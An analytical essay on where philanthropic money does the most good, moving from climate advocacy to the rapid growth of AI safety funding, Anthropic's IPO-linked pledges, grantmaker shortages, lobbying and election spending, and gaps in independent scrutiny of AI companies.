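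It also criticises large environmental groups for opposing deals to speed up permits for energy projects. The groups opposed them because they would have helped some fossil fuel projects too. Faster permits would have let companies build more clean energy while the subsidies lasted, giving more places jobs and tax revenue to defend.

Founders Pledge has a stake in this account because it has funded conservative climate groups since 2023, and in 2025 it committed another $22.8 million through DEPLOY/US, which supports such groups. Support from both parties also doesn't guarantee that funding will last, as the cuts to PEPFAR showed. Even so, a rough estimate of the imbalance is enough to support the main point, which is that a field that depends on one party's law needs advocates who can talk to the other party before that party wins power.

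The July law also shows how hard it can be to decide what to defend. Founders Pledge had argued in January that subsidies for wind, solar and electric cars mattered less for the long run because those technologies would keep growing without subsidies. It preferred to protect credits for newer technologies such as advanced nuclear and enhanced geothermal power, and Congress did keep credits of that kind. A donor who cared most about emissions over the next ten years would still count the law as a serious defeat.

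### Steering other people's money

Johannes Ackva, who manages Founders Pledge's climate fund, says that philanthropy is about 1/200th of climate spending, so donors should support groups that influence the rest. As in the earlier watchdog example, a small improvement in that spending could be worth far more than the grants that caused it. An obvious change to push for comes from Abraham and colleagues, who argue that public money should stop competing with private investors in established technologies and move to areas such as industry, where investors are still wary.

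It is hard to tell whether a grant changed anything. Carbon180 recommended a large increase in federal money for carbon removal, and the 2021 infrastructure law provided $3.5 billion for machines that take carbon dioxide from the air. Founders Pledge's grant to the group was $400,000, about 0.011% of that sum. If the public money was as useful per dollar as the grant would have been elsewhere, the grant was worth making if it raised the chance of the funding by only 0.011 percentage points. Nobody could detect an effect that small, and the same calculation would justify a grant to almost any group that lobbied for the law. Founders Pledge's best evidence is that few other groups were pushing for carbon removal, which makes it plausible that Carbon180 had influence but doesn't show how much.

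The survival of the Loan Programs Office is a similar case. Founders Pledge gave DEPLOY/US $1 million to coordinate eight conservative groups to defend it, and says that "their efforts succeeded". But the energy secretary had praised the office as lean and efficient, so the administration may have wanted to keep it anyway. Congress also created a new Energy Dominance Financing programme there with $1 billion. The effect of saving the office on emissions depends on what it now lends to.

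Funders sometimes credit a grant with an effect that came before it. In April 2025, Founders Pledge began funding the EU Climate Innovation Hub, which coordinates European advocacy groups. As early evidence that the grant was working, Founders Pledge cites the close match between the EU's Clean Industrial Deal and the hub's priorities. But the European Commission had published the deal that February, so the grant could not have influenced it, although the advocacy groups may well have.

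Leverage figures can also overstate influence. According to Giving Green's *Making Your Climate Dollars Count When Government Won't* (2025), each dollar the organisation receives "unlocks another $25.90" for climate work. Some of the donors it advises would presumably have given to other climate groups without its advice. If half of the money would have gone to equally good groups anyway, the true figure would be about $13.

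Effects on markets are somewhat easier to observe. In India, a philanthropic programme helped the state-owned company EESL combine orders for ceiling fans that use half the usual electricity. Mountford says that this cut costs by up to 30% and that the fans' market share tripled. The link between bulk orders and lower prices is direct enough to believe, though an evaluator would still want to know how quickly efficient fans were spreading in similar markets. The evidence that the Drive Electric Campaign, which has more than 240 partner organisations, made a difference is weaker. Electric cars reached the campaign's target of 15% of sales across four large markets four years early, but battery costs were falling and governments were subsidising the cars, so they might have reached it anyway.

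Better evidence is sometimes possible. In 2023 Founders Pledge gave $1 million to the Energy for Growth Hub, which scores countries on whether they publish their contracts with power companies. The hub expanded its scoring from 12 countries to 23, and Ghana has since launched sub-Saharan Africa's first public register of such contracts. Ghana's reform could be a coincidence, but a researcher could compare later reforms in countries the hub scored early with those in countries it scored late or not at all. This would work only if the hub didn't start with the countries most likely to reform.

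Steering is therefore a reasonable purpose for a small funder in a crowded field but, like Open Society's advice, it gives no criterion for when to leave. A funder that can't measure its influence won't notice when it has lost it. The funder can guard against this by writing down, before each grant, which decision it hopes to change, who else is pushing for the same result, and what it expects to happen without the grant.

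## New money in AI safety and what it buys

Foundations increased their climate grants three and a half times between 2019 and 2024. Funders of AI safety expect to more than triple their giving in one year, from 2025 to 2026. Most of the new grants are too recent to have produced results, so a funder deciding whether to stay has to rely on weaker evidence, such as who else is paying and what the field lacks.

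AI safety work deals both with people who misuse AI systems and with systems that do things their makers never intended. *Interpretability* researchers study what happens inside a model to explain its behaviour. Others test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a virus. Redwood Research works on *AI control*, building safeguards that hold even if a model tries to get around them. Policy groups work on laws and standards, and training programmes help scientists and officials move into the field.

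### Companies and governments

AI companies have their own safety researchers, who can study models before release. The companies say little about what these teams cost, but even a small share of their revenue is a lot for this field. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Sataua, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, 2026). If it spent 1% of that on safety research, it would have spent $163 million in six months, compared with the little over $140 million that Coefficient Giving granted for technical safety research in all of 2025.

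Some safety research improves products, so companies will pay for it without a philanthropist's help. Safety researchers helped develop a way to train models using people's ratings of the models' answers. The method made chatbots more useful, companies adopted it, and the number of papers on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. A foundation now has little reason to fund ordinary work on it. The same may be happening with interpretability. Papers on it rose from 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025, while recorded grants specifically for it total only about $1 million. Companies, universities and general grants to research groups probably paid for most of that work.

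A company can also drop a safety programme quickly. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later, after its two leaders left.

Companies also spend on problems related to AI safety. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to help operators of essential American services defend against cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The programme offers AI tools, training and technical help. It could prevent harm, but it does not pay anyone to check OpenAI's own models.

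Governments are spending less than one might expect from the number of new institutes. Britain has made the largest recorded commitments, with about $159 million for its AI Security Institute and $74 million through ARIA, an agency for high-risk research. Canada has committed $36.5 million, the US National Science Foundation $20 million and Australia $19.7 million. Together these five sums, which cover several years, are less than a third of what Coefficient expects to give in 2026. Tallies of announced grants miss many philanthropic grants, which is the only reason they can make governments look like the field's largest source of money since 2023. One such tally comes to $335 million from all sources between 2024 and mid-2026, which is less than Coefficient gave in 2025.

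Most of the new money in AI safety has therefore come from large donors and probably from companies, whereas governments supplied most of it as HIV and biosecurity went mainstream. Coefficient is one of the early funders and has supported the field for about a decade. Much of the mainstreaming that a small fund has seen since starting around the same time is Coefficient's growth.

### What philanthropists give

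The table uses figures from Manifund's mid-2026 bulletin and counts only money and staff for AI safety. All 2026 figures are forecasts. Those marked "est." are Manifund's extrapolations or guesses, or leave out grants the funder did not publish.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff | 2026 money per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m (est.) | $1,000m | 70 | $14m |
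| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m (est.) | 13 | $27m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m (est.) | 2 | $125m |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | $100m | 8 | $13m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | 8 | $4m |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20m | 2 | $10m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m (est.) | 2 | $10m |
| Manifund | $6m | $6m (est.) | 1 | $6m |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $4m | 1 | $4m |
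| Total | $541m | $1,780m | 107 | $17m |

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund handle perhaps another $13 million a year between them.

The 2026 total counts some money twice. Coefficient gives money to BlueDot, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient's budget, also backs Lightcone Commons. But even removing Lightcone Commons, Manifund and BlueDot would lower the total by less than 2%.

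The three largest forecasts matter much more because they make up 90% of the total. Coefficient's 2025 figure covers only grants it published, so the table overstates its growth if the 2026 forecast includes unpublished ones. Manifund estimated Longview's figure by doubling the amount Longview moved in the first half of the year, so one unusually large gift in those months could have inflated the estimate.

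The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is the least certain figure, because it is for a programme called AI Resilience that covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, as well as the safety of AI models. If the four areas received equal shares, model safety would get about $63 million and the field's total would fall to $1.6 billion. Even then, giving would have almost tripled in a year. The foundation's zero for 2025 refers only to AI safety, as it launched a $50 million fund for community nonprofits that year. In 2026 it gave another $50 million to 163 such groups (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026) and more than $125 million for health datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026).

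The field still depends heavily on one funder, Coefficient, which by these figures supplied 74% of the money in 2025 and will supply 56% in 2026.

### The comparison with climate giving

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) put philanthropy for reducing emissions at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what AI safety received in 2024.

That ratio implies that AI safety received around $600 million in 2024, more than Manifund counted for 2025. Coefficient must have counted something Manifund left out, so the old ratio is not directly comparable with one based on Manifund's totals. It is safer to compare Manifund's totals for 2025 and 2026 with ClimateWorks's estimate of $11.7 billion to $18.4 billion in climate giving in 2024. On that basis, climate received 22 to 34 times as much as AI safety in 2025, and will receive 7 to 10 times as much in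 2026 if climate giving stays the same.

The gap has therefore shrunk by about two thirds in a year, and arguments that relied on the 20 to 1 ratio are now much weaker. But the ratio, like any measure of neglectedness, was only a rough guide to the value of the next grant.

### The wealth still to come

Anthropic published its filing to go public on 26 October 2026 and priced its shares at $83 on 18 November. Its charitable commitments consist of three separate pools of shares, as Canelakes explains in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026). The table values them at the 23 November closing price of $87.64 a share and uses a TechCrunch estimate of what employees have pledged.

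| Pool | Approximate value | When charities might receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable |
| Employees' pledged shares and the company's match | $70 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Seven founders' pledges | $118 billion | Some from about May 2027, the rest by about November 2027 if the founders choose |

The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The pledges are not legally binding. The filing calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when to give, how much to give each time, or who will receive it. They have one less reason than most founders to keep their shares because, according to Sataua, each can give away 98% of their stake and still help decide how to cast the founders' controlling vote.

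Employees' gifts are more certain. Anthropic matches each share they pledge with up to three of its own, and about half the staff take part. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company's accounts already show a large non-cash expense related to this giving. However, employees can put the shares in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on to working charities. In the United States, more than a third of these accounts make no grants in a given year.

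Much of the money may never go to AI safety. Anthropic says its safety research will continue inside the company and that the Public Benefit Fund will make other kinds of giving possible, as Olson reported in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026). One use it has suggested is dealing with AI's effects on jobs. Its other recent commitments are mostly for similar work, including $200 million for research and action on the labour market, $150 million for fellowships that help nonprofits use AI, and $50 million for nonprofits around San Francisco. By comparison, it has given $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

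Individual donors have their own interests too. *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million* (Fore, 2026) describes a donation to improve the lives of farm animals. Charities working on global poverty also hope for a share of the new money. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has secured investment to supply more of its recipients with mobile phones.

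Even a small share of the employees' pool would make a difference to AI safety. If a tenth of it went to the field over ten years, that would add $700 million a year, almost 40% of the total expected for 2026. A fiftieth would add $140 million a year, about as much as Coefficient's technical grants in 2025.

OpenAI's wealth is just as hard to count on. Its foundation owns 26% of the company, a stake that Olson values at about $130 billion, which implies that the company is worth $500 billion. Investors valued OpenAI at about $850 billion earlier in 2026, which would make the stake worth about $220 billion. At either valuation, the $1 billion the foundation plans to give to all causes in 2026 is less than 1% of its stake.

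### Money that depends on AI companies' shares

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects new wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. Stan (2026) notes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this projection depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public, and that outside scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Anthropic has since gone public, but its shares fell from $97.17 at the close of the first day to $87.64 two trading days later.

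A drop that size would not trouble a funder planning for the next decade, but a crash would, particularly if a serious accident or a scandal at an AI company caused it. Grants for outside scrutiny could then shrink just when the public most needed someone to find out what had happened. Coefficient may also be exposed, because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, though he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025.

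AI safety has already lost one large donor suddenly. The Future Fund, financed by the founders and staff of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave the field an estimated $32 million between February and August 2022. FTX collapsed that November, and some grantees had to give money back. Some people had left their jobs to start safety organisations, relying on FTX's money, and then had to compete with each other for other grants. Anthropic is only partly comparable to FTX, because it is a real business with audited accounts.

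### Whether returns have fallen

Coefficient's technical safety team tripled its staff in about a year and increased its grants from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. Julian Hazell, who works at Coefficient, said that the spread of impact per dollar had stayed about the same. If returns were logarithmic and nothing else had changed, an extra dollar in 2025 would have done less than 30% as much good as an extra dollar in 2024.

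Both could be true if the team had been short of time rather than good applicants. Imagine that a funder receives 90 good proposals a year but can evaluate only 30, which it picks more or less by chance. If it triples its staff, it can fund all 90 with no fall in average quality. Quality will fall only when the backlog runs out and the funder has to lower its standards. If this is what happened, the 2025 result is good evidence that the team had a backlog of good proposals in 2024, but weak evidence of how well it could spend $1 billion in 2026.

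The opportunities themselves may also have improved. Coefficient Giving says that better AI models have given safety researchers useful tools, and that AI progress has attracted more qualified researchers and more political interest. The danger may have grown too. Coefficient Giving cites a survey in which experts and forecasters estimated that a model able to match top virologists on certain tests would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic fivefold by 2028. Models reached some of those abilities within months. In the earlier model, these changes raise *k*, the importance and tractability of the work. But without the queue, *k* would have had to rise by a factor of three and a half in a year to offset the growth in spending, which is hard to believe.

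The larger problem is that Coefficient judged its own grants. The staff who rated the 2025 grants had chosen them, and they were rating expected results, since most research takes longer than a year to prove useful. They also had a reason to favor the conclusion they reached, because it supported hiring more staff. Outside experts could check that conclusion by rating a mix of 2024 and 2025 proposals without knowing the dates. Until somebody does, Hazell's statement is mainly evidence that staff had not noticed a sharp fall in quality.

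Impact per dollar also leaves out displacement. Coefficient admits that it was slow to expand technical funding and says it is glad the Tactical Opportunities Fund was already making grants in the area. As Coefficient catches up, it may increasingly pay for projects that the smaller fund would have supported. Both could then report excellent grants while together adding less than their budgets suggest.

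Older grants provide somewhat better evidence because other people have chosen to use the results, which makes the work harder for a funder to overrate than if only its own staff had judged it. Coefficient paid for Cybench, a test of hacking ability from Stanford University that evaluators now use before companies release new models. It also supported Redwood's early work on AI control, and the UK's AI Security Institute has since taken up the same research. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, has supplied figures to newspapers and the British government.

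But Coefficient selected these successes from ten years of grants, and adoption shows that the work was useful to someone, not that it prevented harm. Most of the successes also date from years when the field was much smaller. Like the early HIV clinics in the first section, they may raise the average impact of past grants but be a poor guide to what a funder's next dollar would achieve.

### Too few people to give it away

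In late 2025 Hazell estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluated AI safety grants. Coefficient had three grant investigators on its technical safety team that November, or one for every $47 million it gave in the area that year. In its 2024 annual review, Coefficient said technical spending had grown too slowly, partly because it had trouble hiring senior staff.

The table above lists 107 staff, but many of them presumably work on legal matters, payments or donor relations. If the field still has only 30 to 60 evaluators, each will have to handle $30 million to $59 million in 2026. Tyler John, who used to work at Coefficient, says good proposals there often waited too long or were rejected because nobody had time to assess them properly. He and Hazell both work in grantmaking and would like more people to join, but their accounts fit Coefficient's admission that it could not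 spend fast enough.

New funders make the shortage of experienced people worse at first, because they recruit from existing funders. Jacob Trefethen, who co-wrote the OpenAI Foundation's announcement about health data, previously worked at Coefficient. The field gains a second large funder, but the number of experienced people stays the same until somebody trains more.

Funders could need fewer evaluators if they made larger grants, as Coefficient did with its $36 million for Redwood, because one careful investigation can then direct as much money as hundreds of small ones. But large grants favour existing organisations, and when few people can assess unknown applicants, funders will tend to give more to those they already know.

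Money goes unspent whether a funder lacks evaluators or good projects, so the two problems are easy to confuse. When a funder hires more evaluators, the quality of its grants should hold steady if evaluators were the constraint, but fall if projects were, because more staff would be competing to fund the same few applicants. Coefficient says quality held steady when it hired more evaluators in 2025. But projects seem to be getting scarcer at the scale funders now want. Coefficient's September call for founders suggests that it no longer expects existing groups to absorb its budget. At least 24 new groups appeared in 2024, but many have five people or fewer and could not use $10 million well.

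### Competition for researchers

Companies can reduce what a grant buys without displacing any donations, as the earlier example of rising salaries showed. AI companies pay in shares as well as salary. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, according to Pollard. If half have pledged shares worth $23 billion in total, the average is almost $9 million each, before the company's match. Early employees must own most of those shares, and a new recruit would get far less, but no nonprofit can offer its staff anything comparable.

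Anthropic's match on donated shares makes it harder for the researchers that safety nonprofits most want to hire to leave the company. A researcher who cares about charity can reason that if she stays a year, her shares and the match will fund several people like her elsewhere. She may be right, but if enough researchers reason the same way, the nonprofits will have money but too few people to hire.

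Philanthropists also pay to train people who then go to work for companies. Coefficient supports MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, some of them at AI companies. A foundation might be content with that, since a researcher inside a company can study models that outsiders never see. But the company might otherwise have trained the same person at its own expense, in which case part of the grant only saved it money. A training funder could estimate that part by tracking how many of the applicants who just missed a place were hired by companies anyway.

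The loss matters most for work that has to be independent. When a researcher moves from Redwood to an AI company, safety research may stay at the same level or rise, but one fewer person can investigate that company from outside. A count of everyone working on safety would not show this, much as the total budget of Inglesby's biosecurity centre did not show that it had lost its freedom to choose its own questions.

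The listing may eventually move some people from industry to nonprofits. Once employees can sell their shares in 2027, some will be rich enough to work for a nonprofit at any salary, or to start one. Others will retire, found companies or stay where they are. Nobody knows which group will be larger, so a funder planning to leave the field because it cannot hire researchers has a reason to wait until late 2027 before deciding.

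### Whether the field still lacks money

In October 2025 Coefficient said that AI safety was profoundly underfunded and gave four reasons for other donors to join. First, Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, declines some projects that Coefficient's staff think are excellent. Second, policy groups gain credibility from having varied donors. Third, independent funders can correct Coefficient's mistakes. Fourth, the field's total funding is too low for the size of the risk. Coefficient says that, for these reasons, it can usually offer outside donors opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal safety grant.

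Only the last reason concerns total funding, and it is weaker now because the field's yearly funding has roughly tripled since Coefficient wrote the essay. Coefficient was also asking for money at the time. "Too low for the size of the risk" is partly a claim about importance, but a problem could threaten everyone alive and still have few good uses for another $100 million this year.

The other three reasons concern where the money comes from, so growth in the total does not address them. If nearly all the new money comes from people who share Coefficient's views or made their fortunes at AI companies, the field may have three times the budget and much the same blind spots. This makes the 2 to 5 times figure more believable than the general plea, although both come from Coefficient.

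Coefficient also mentions an implicit match. Some grantees want no more than half of their money from one source, so each dollar from another donor lets Good Ventures give about one more. Counting both dollars in full overstates the benefit if Good Ventures would have spent its dollar on AI safety anyway. Suppose a dollar does 3 units of good at such a grantee and 1 unit at Good Ventures' next-best safety grant. The other donor's dollar does 3 units, and moving the matched dollar adds 2, for a total of 5 rather than 6. The match would add even less if the next-best grant were nearly as good.

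Research probably no longer lacks money, at least for technical work of the kind that large funders like. Grantmakers are in short supply, Coefficient is searching for founders, and the Long-Term Future Fund's managers concluded that they had better things to do than evaluate more grants. If a small foundation gives $1 million to a well-known laboratory in 2026, Coefficient, Longview or Macroscopic would very likely have funded the same work. The gift then frees money for a funder that already has trouble spending its budget.

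That argument is much weaker for applicants whom the large funders have no time to assess. While that backlog lasts, a small funder's grant displaces little other money, because these applicants would often get no answer otherwise. An early funder may therefore contribute more through its judgement than its money. A funder with two experienced evaluators and $5 million a year supplies about 0.3% of the field's expected funding in 2026, but between 3% and 7% of the people who can decide where that funding should go.

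## Which parts of AI safety still lack money

Some AI safety work that lacks money today will get it once the large funders hire more staff or Anthropic's employees start to sell their shares. A small funder that supports such work may be redundant within a year or two, so it should look for gaps that the new money is unlikely to fill.

### A test for lasting gaps

One test is whether a government, an AI company and a large foundation would each have a lasting reason not to fund the work. Having to pay tax on lobbying is a lasting reason for a foundation, whereas a foundation with nobody to assess interpretability grants can hire someone.

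This test would have identified Romania's needle exchanges before 2010. Politicians gained little by helping people who inject drugs, no company stood to profit, and the Global Fund's rules excluded members of the European Union. The test would not have identified HIV treatment, because governments were willing to pay for it.

| Work | Why a government might refuse | Why an AI company might refuse | Why a large foundation might refuse |
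|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying and election campaigns | It would be paying for pressure on itself | New rules could cost it money | US tax law penalises it |
| Independent scrutiny of AI companies | It wants its own AI industry to succeed | It would be paying its critics | Its donors may have ties to the companies |
| Conservative policy groups | It may be run by the other party | The group would look bought | Its name could hurt the group |
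| Policy groups outside the US | It may dislike the group's advice | The group would look bought | American money can look like foreign influence |
| AI welfare, seizure of power and similar subjects | Few voters ask for it | The findings could restrict its products | There are few organisations to fund |

The final entry in the last column is the weakest, because a shortage of organisations can end.

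The test shows whether a gap is likely to last, but not whether anyone should fill it, because all three funders would also refuse to pay for useless work. The test also leaves out individual donors, who can support some things that institutions cannot.

### Lobbying and elections

In 2025 the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a 501(c)(4), reportedly spent $310,000 on federal lobbying, while eleven large technology companies spent more than $105 million. An appeal on a forum for effective altruists cited this gap as a reason for donors to support lobbying groups instead of research charities.

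The contrast is overstated. The $105 million covers all of the companies' lobbying, including on subjects unrelated to AI. OpenAI alone spent about $3 million, ten times as much as the Action Fund. The appeal called the Action Fund the largest safety group of its kind, but Americans for Responsible Innovation, another 501(c)(4), seems to have a bigger team. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* puts the fund's own spending at about $420,000 once an outside firm is counted, though the site's automated check could not confirm this. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026) reports that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI work in 2025. That is a better measure of the other side, though it includes clients who wanted different things.

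The appeal also reported that only three of the 158 AI grants Coefficient Giving listed for 2025 were for policy work, based on a search for the word "policy". A reader named five more, each above $1 million, including grants to the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Center for a New American Security. The author admitted that the search was a poor method. The corrected count is at least eight, but the five added grants all appear to have gone to charities, which can lobby only within limits. The only large grant to a 501(c)(4) that the author found was $3 million for Americans for Responsible Innovation in 2024.

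A former employee of the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group that closed in 2025 for lack of money, estimated that direct advocacy received perhaps 2.5% of AI safety funding, or about $20 million a year. The true share could be anywhere from 1% to 15%. The group had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years. The former employee blamed its closure partly on funders who held advocacy to too high a standard and partly on the group's own mistakes, such as hiring too quickly. The closure is therefore only weak evidence that good lobbying groups cannot raise money.

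Far more political money arrived in 2026, most visibly through *super PACs*, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Gage's *The AI factions* (2026) reports that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on the midterm elections by 6 November. Groups that favour stronger rules spent $44.4 million of this, and groups that favour lighter rules spent $27.9 million.

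| Groups | Main donors | Results in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future network | Two venture capitalists; OpenAI's president and his wife | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Public First network | Anthropic, its chief executive and its researchers | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

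These results are little evidence of what the money achieved. Democrats won both houses of Congress and flipped more than 40 House seats, and nine of the ten defeated candidates in the last row were Republicans. Public First backed candidates from both parties, and a candidate's party predicted the result better than Public First's support did. Hashim (2026) concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not decide most people's votes. In *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) also call AI's effect on the congressional results unclear, although their employer, the Center for AI Safety, has reason to claim a victory.

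The safety side also lost the most expensive primary. Its candidate, Alex Bores, had written an AI regulation bill in New York. The two largest networks spent $21.3 million for and against him, 42% of all they spent on primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which relays an analysis by The Intercept.

The election showed that money for such campaigns is no longer scarce. The three-funder test would have predicted a lasting gap, but individual donors stepped in and one AI company, Anthropic, wanted stronger rules. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, though it reportedly barred the first $20 million from use in the midterms. A funder that applies the test should therefore ask what each company wants, because companies in the same industry may disagree.

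Ordinary lobbying has changed less. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on it in the third quarter of 2026, up 61% in a year, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Some of this lobbying may help the safety side, as Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists safety standards among the subjects Anthropic lobbied on. But Anthropic is unlikely to pay for a campaign to halt the development of more powerful models or to make developers strictly liable for harm. Lobbying for rules that would be costly for every AI company, including Anthropic, is therefore the most likely to remain short of money.

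Such lobbying may be more valuable over the next few months than before. Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong AI law early in 2027, perhaps with mandatory testing, and thinks it might even consider strict liability. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen asked the Senate for binding safety standards. These established groups have their own donors, so their arrival suggests that money from outside AI safety is starting to fill the gap.

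Nobody has measured how much more money lobbying groups could use well. ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, has asked for $50 million, two and a half times the estimate for all direct advocacy in 2025. A shortage of staff may limit these groups more than a shortage of money, because there are more than ten training fellowships for researchers and none for aspiring lobbyists. But one British lobbyist with five or six years' experience replied to the appeal that only one or two suitable jobs had come up in most of a year. One reply is weak evidence, but it suggests that some groups would find staff if they could pay them.

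### What a gift costs after tax

Private foundations pay a tax on money they spend on lobbying, and individual donors cannot deduct gifts that fund it. Suppose a donor with an income of $5 million plans to give $1 million in cash to a research charity. Under rules that took effect in 2026, she cannot deduct the first $25,000, which is 0.5% of her income. She can deduct the other $975,000 at a rate capped at 35%, which saves her $341,250 in federal tax, so the gift costs her $658,750.

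Giving $658,750 to a lobbying group would cost her the same as her gift to the charity. The lobbying gift would do more good only if each dollar did at least 1.52 times as much good as a dollar given to the charity. State taxes can raise this threshold, and giving shares changes the calculation. The threshold doesn't apply to small gifts. If she gave $25,000 in total that year, she could deduct none of it, so a dollar given to either group would cost her the same.

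Employers' matching programmes can matter much more than tax. If her employer would add $3 million to the charitable gift and nothing to the lobbying gift, each lobbying dollar would have to do about six times as much good as a charitable one. Anthropic's match for employees can be that large relative to the gift. Most donor-advised funds also cannot give much to 501(c)(4)s, so the shares employees have already placed in them are largely unavailable for lobbying. Anthropic's listing could therefore make research charities far richer without doing the same for lobbying groups. Employees will have other shares to sell in 2027, but if they spend that money on politics, they will lose both the deduction and the match.

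### Scrutiny by people the companies do not pay

Some groups that examine AI companies from outside are well funded, such as Redwood, which has $36 million from Coefficient. Such groups have more trouble finding money from people with no connection to the companies. Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation account for about 70% of the philanthropic money that Manifund expects in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation owns a quarter of OpenAI. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) describes Coefficient as having close ties to many leading AI executives, especially at Anthropic.

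These ties do not mean that either funder would interfere with a grantee, but a group that found a serious fault in an Anthropic model, or found none, would be easier to believe if its money came from donors without such ties. As more of the field's money comes from AI shares, those donors will supply a smaller part of it, so the shortage of independent funding could grow even as total funding rises.

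Outside investigators need access to AI companies' models as well as money. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies complained that when transparency is voluntary, companies decide how much to disclose. An investigator with $10 million and no access can test the models a company has released but not the ones it is using internally. How much money this work can use therefore depends partly on whether Congress requires companies to give investigators access. Testing is also getting more expensive. METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, had enough money in early 2025, but its computing costs were rising very fast.

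A law requiring independent audits would bring in new money, because someone would have to pay the auditors. If AI companies chose and paid them, the auditors would have a reason to be lenient. Philanthropists could then stop funding routine tests and instead pay people to check the auditors, which would cost less.

Some older watchdogs have started to examine the AI industry's political spending. The Project On Government Oversight and Issue One both track its lobbying. Issue One's *Big Tech Injects Huge Sums Into Influence Operations* (2026) found that 11 technology companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on lobbying in the first three months of 2026. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in political donations from AI companies, executives and investors, including donations from both Anthropic and OpenAI. An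 organisation that relied on Anthropic's money might have left Anthropic's donations out. But these groups specialise in political spending, and few of them could examine an AI model.

### Groups that need a different funder's name

Coefficient Giving argues that a policy group's donors affect who will listen to it. A conservative think tank gains from having donors other conservatives recognise, and a group that works on European law gains from having European donors. In most other charitable work, such as buying malaria nets, a dollar is worth the same whoever gives it.

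Coefficient says that some conservative groups may not suit Good Ventures, its main donor, even when they could do influential work on AI. A recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund reported in early 2025 that Good Ventures had stopped supporting many Republican-leaning think tanks, including the Foundation for American Innovation. A similar imbalance caused trouble for climate donors when Republicans took power in 2025. AI safety's allies have just won Congress, but they still need Republicans. If Democrats hold 56 Senate seats, as Hashim thought possible, they need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and then President Trump's signature.

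Money for conservative groups has started to arrive. In July, Public First Action launched a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The project does not solve the problem Coefficient described, because Public First Action's best-known donor is Anthropic, which Trump's allies have been attacking. Four of the five Republicans whom Gage lists as backed by Public First also lost in November. A conservative donor with no link to Anthropic could still offer something that Public First cannot.

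The problem abroad is similar. The recommender estimated that, in early 2025, more than 20 think tanks outside the United States were reluctant to appear influenced by an American organisation. Their own governments might fund some of them, but a group that depends on public money may hesitate to criticise the ministry that funds it. Support from the leading AI companies would be even more awkward, since they are mostly American too. Most of the new fortunes are also American, and Anthropic's listing will create few European donors unless some of its staff come from Europe or move there.

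It is uncertain how much money these groups could use. Many are small, and one that grew quickly on a single donor's money would still depend on that donor, even if the donor was European. Several modest donors would solve this problem better than one large one. There is little evidence on whether such donors have appeared since 2025, so a funder considering this niche should start by asking the think tanks how much they have raised and from whom.

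### The claim that outside donors can do better

Coefficient estimates that outside donors can usually find grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal safety grant, largely because of gaps like these. The estimate compares the weakest grant Good Ventures still makes with the ones Coefficient would recommend to others, which are presumably the best of those Good Ventures doesn't fund, so a donor who picked a conservative think tank at random would have no reason to expect the same result.

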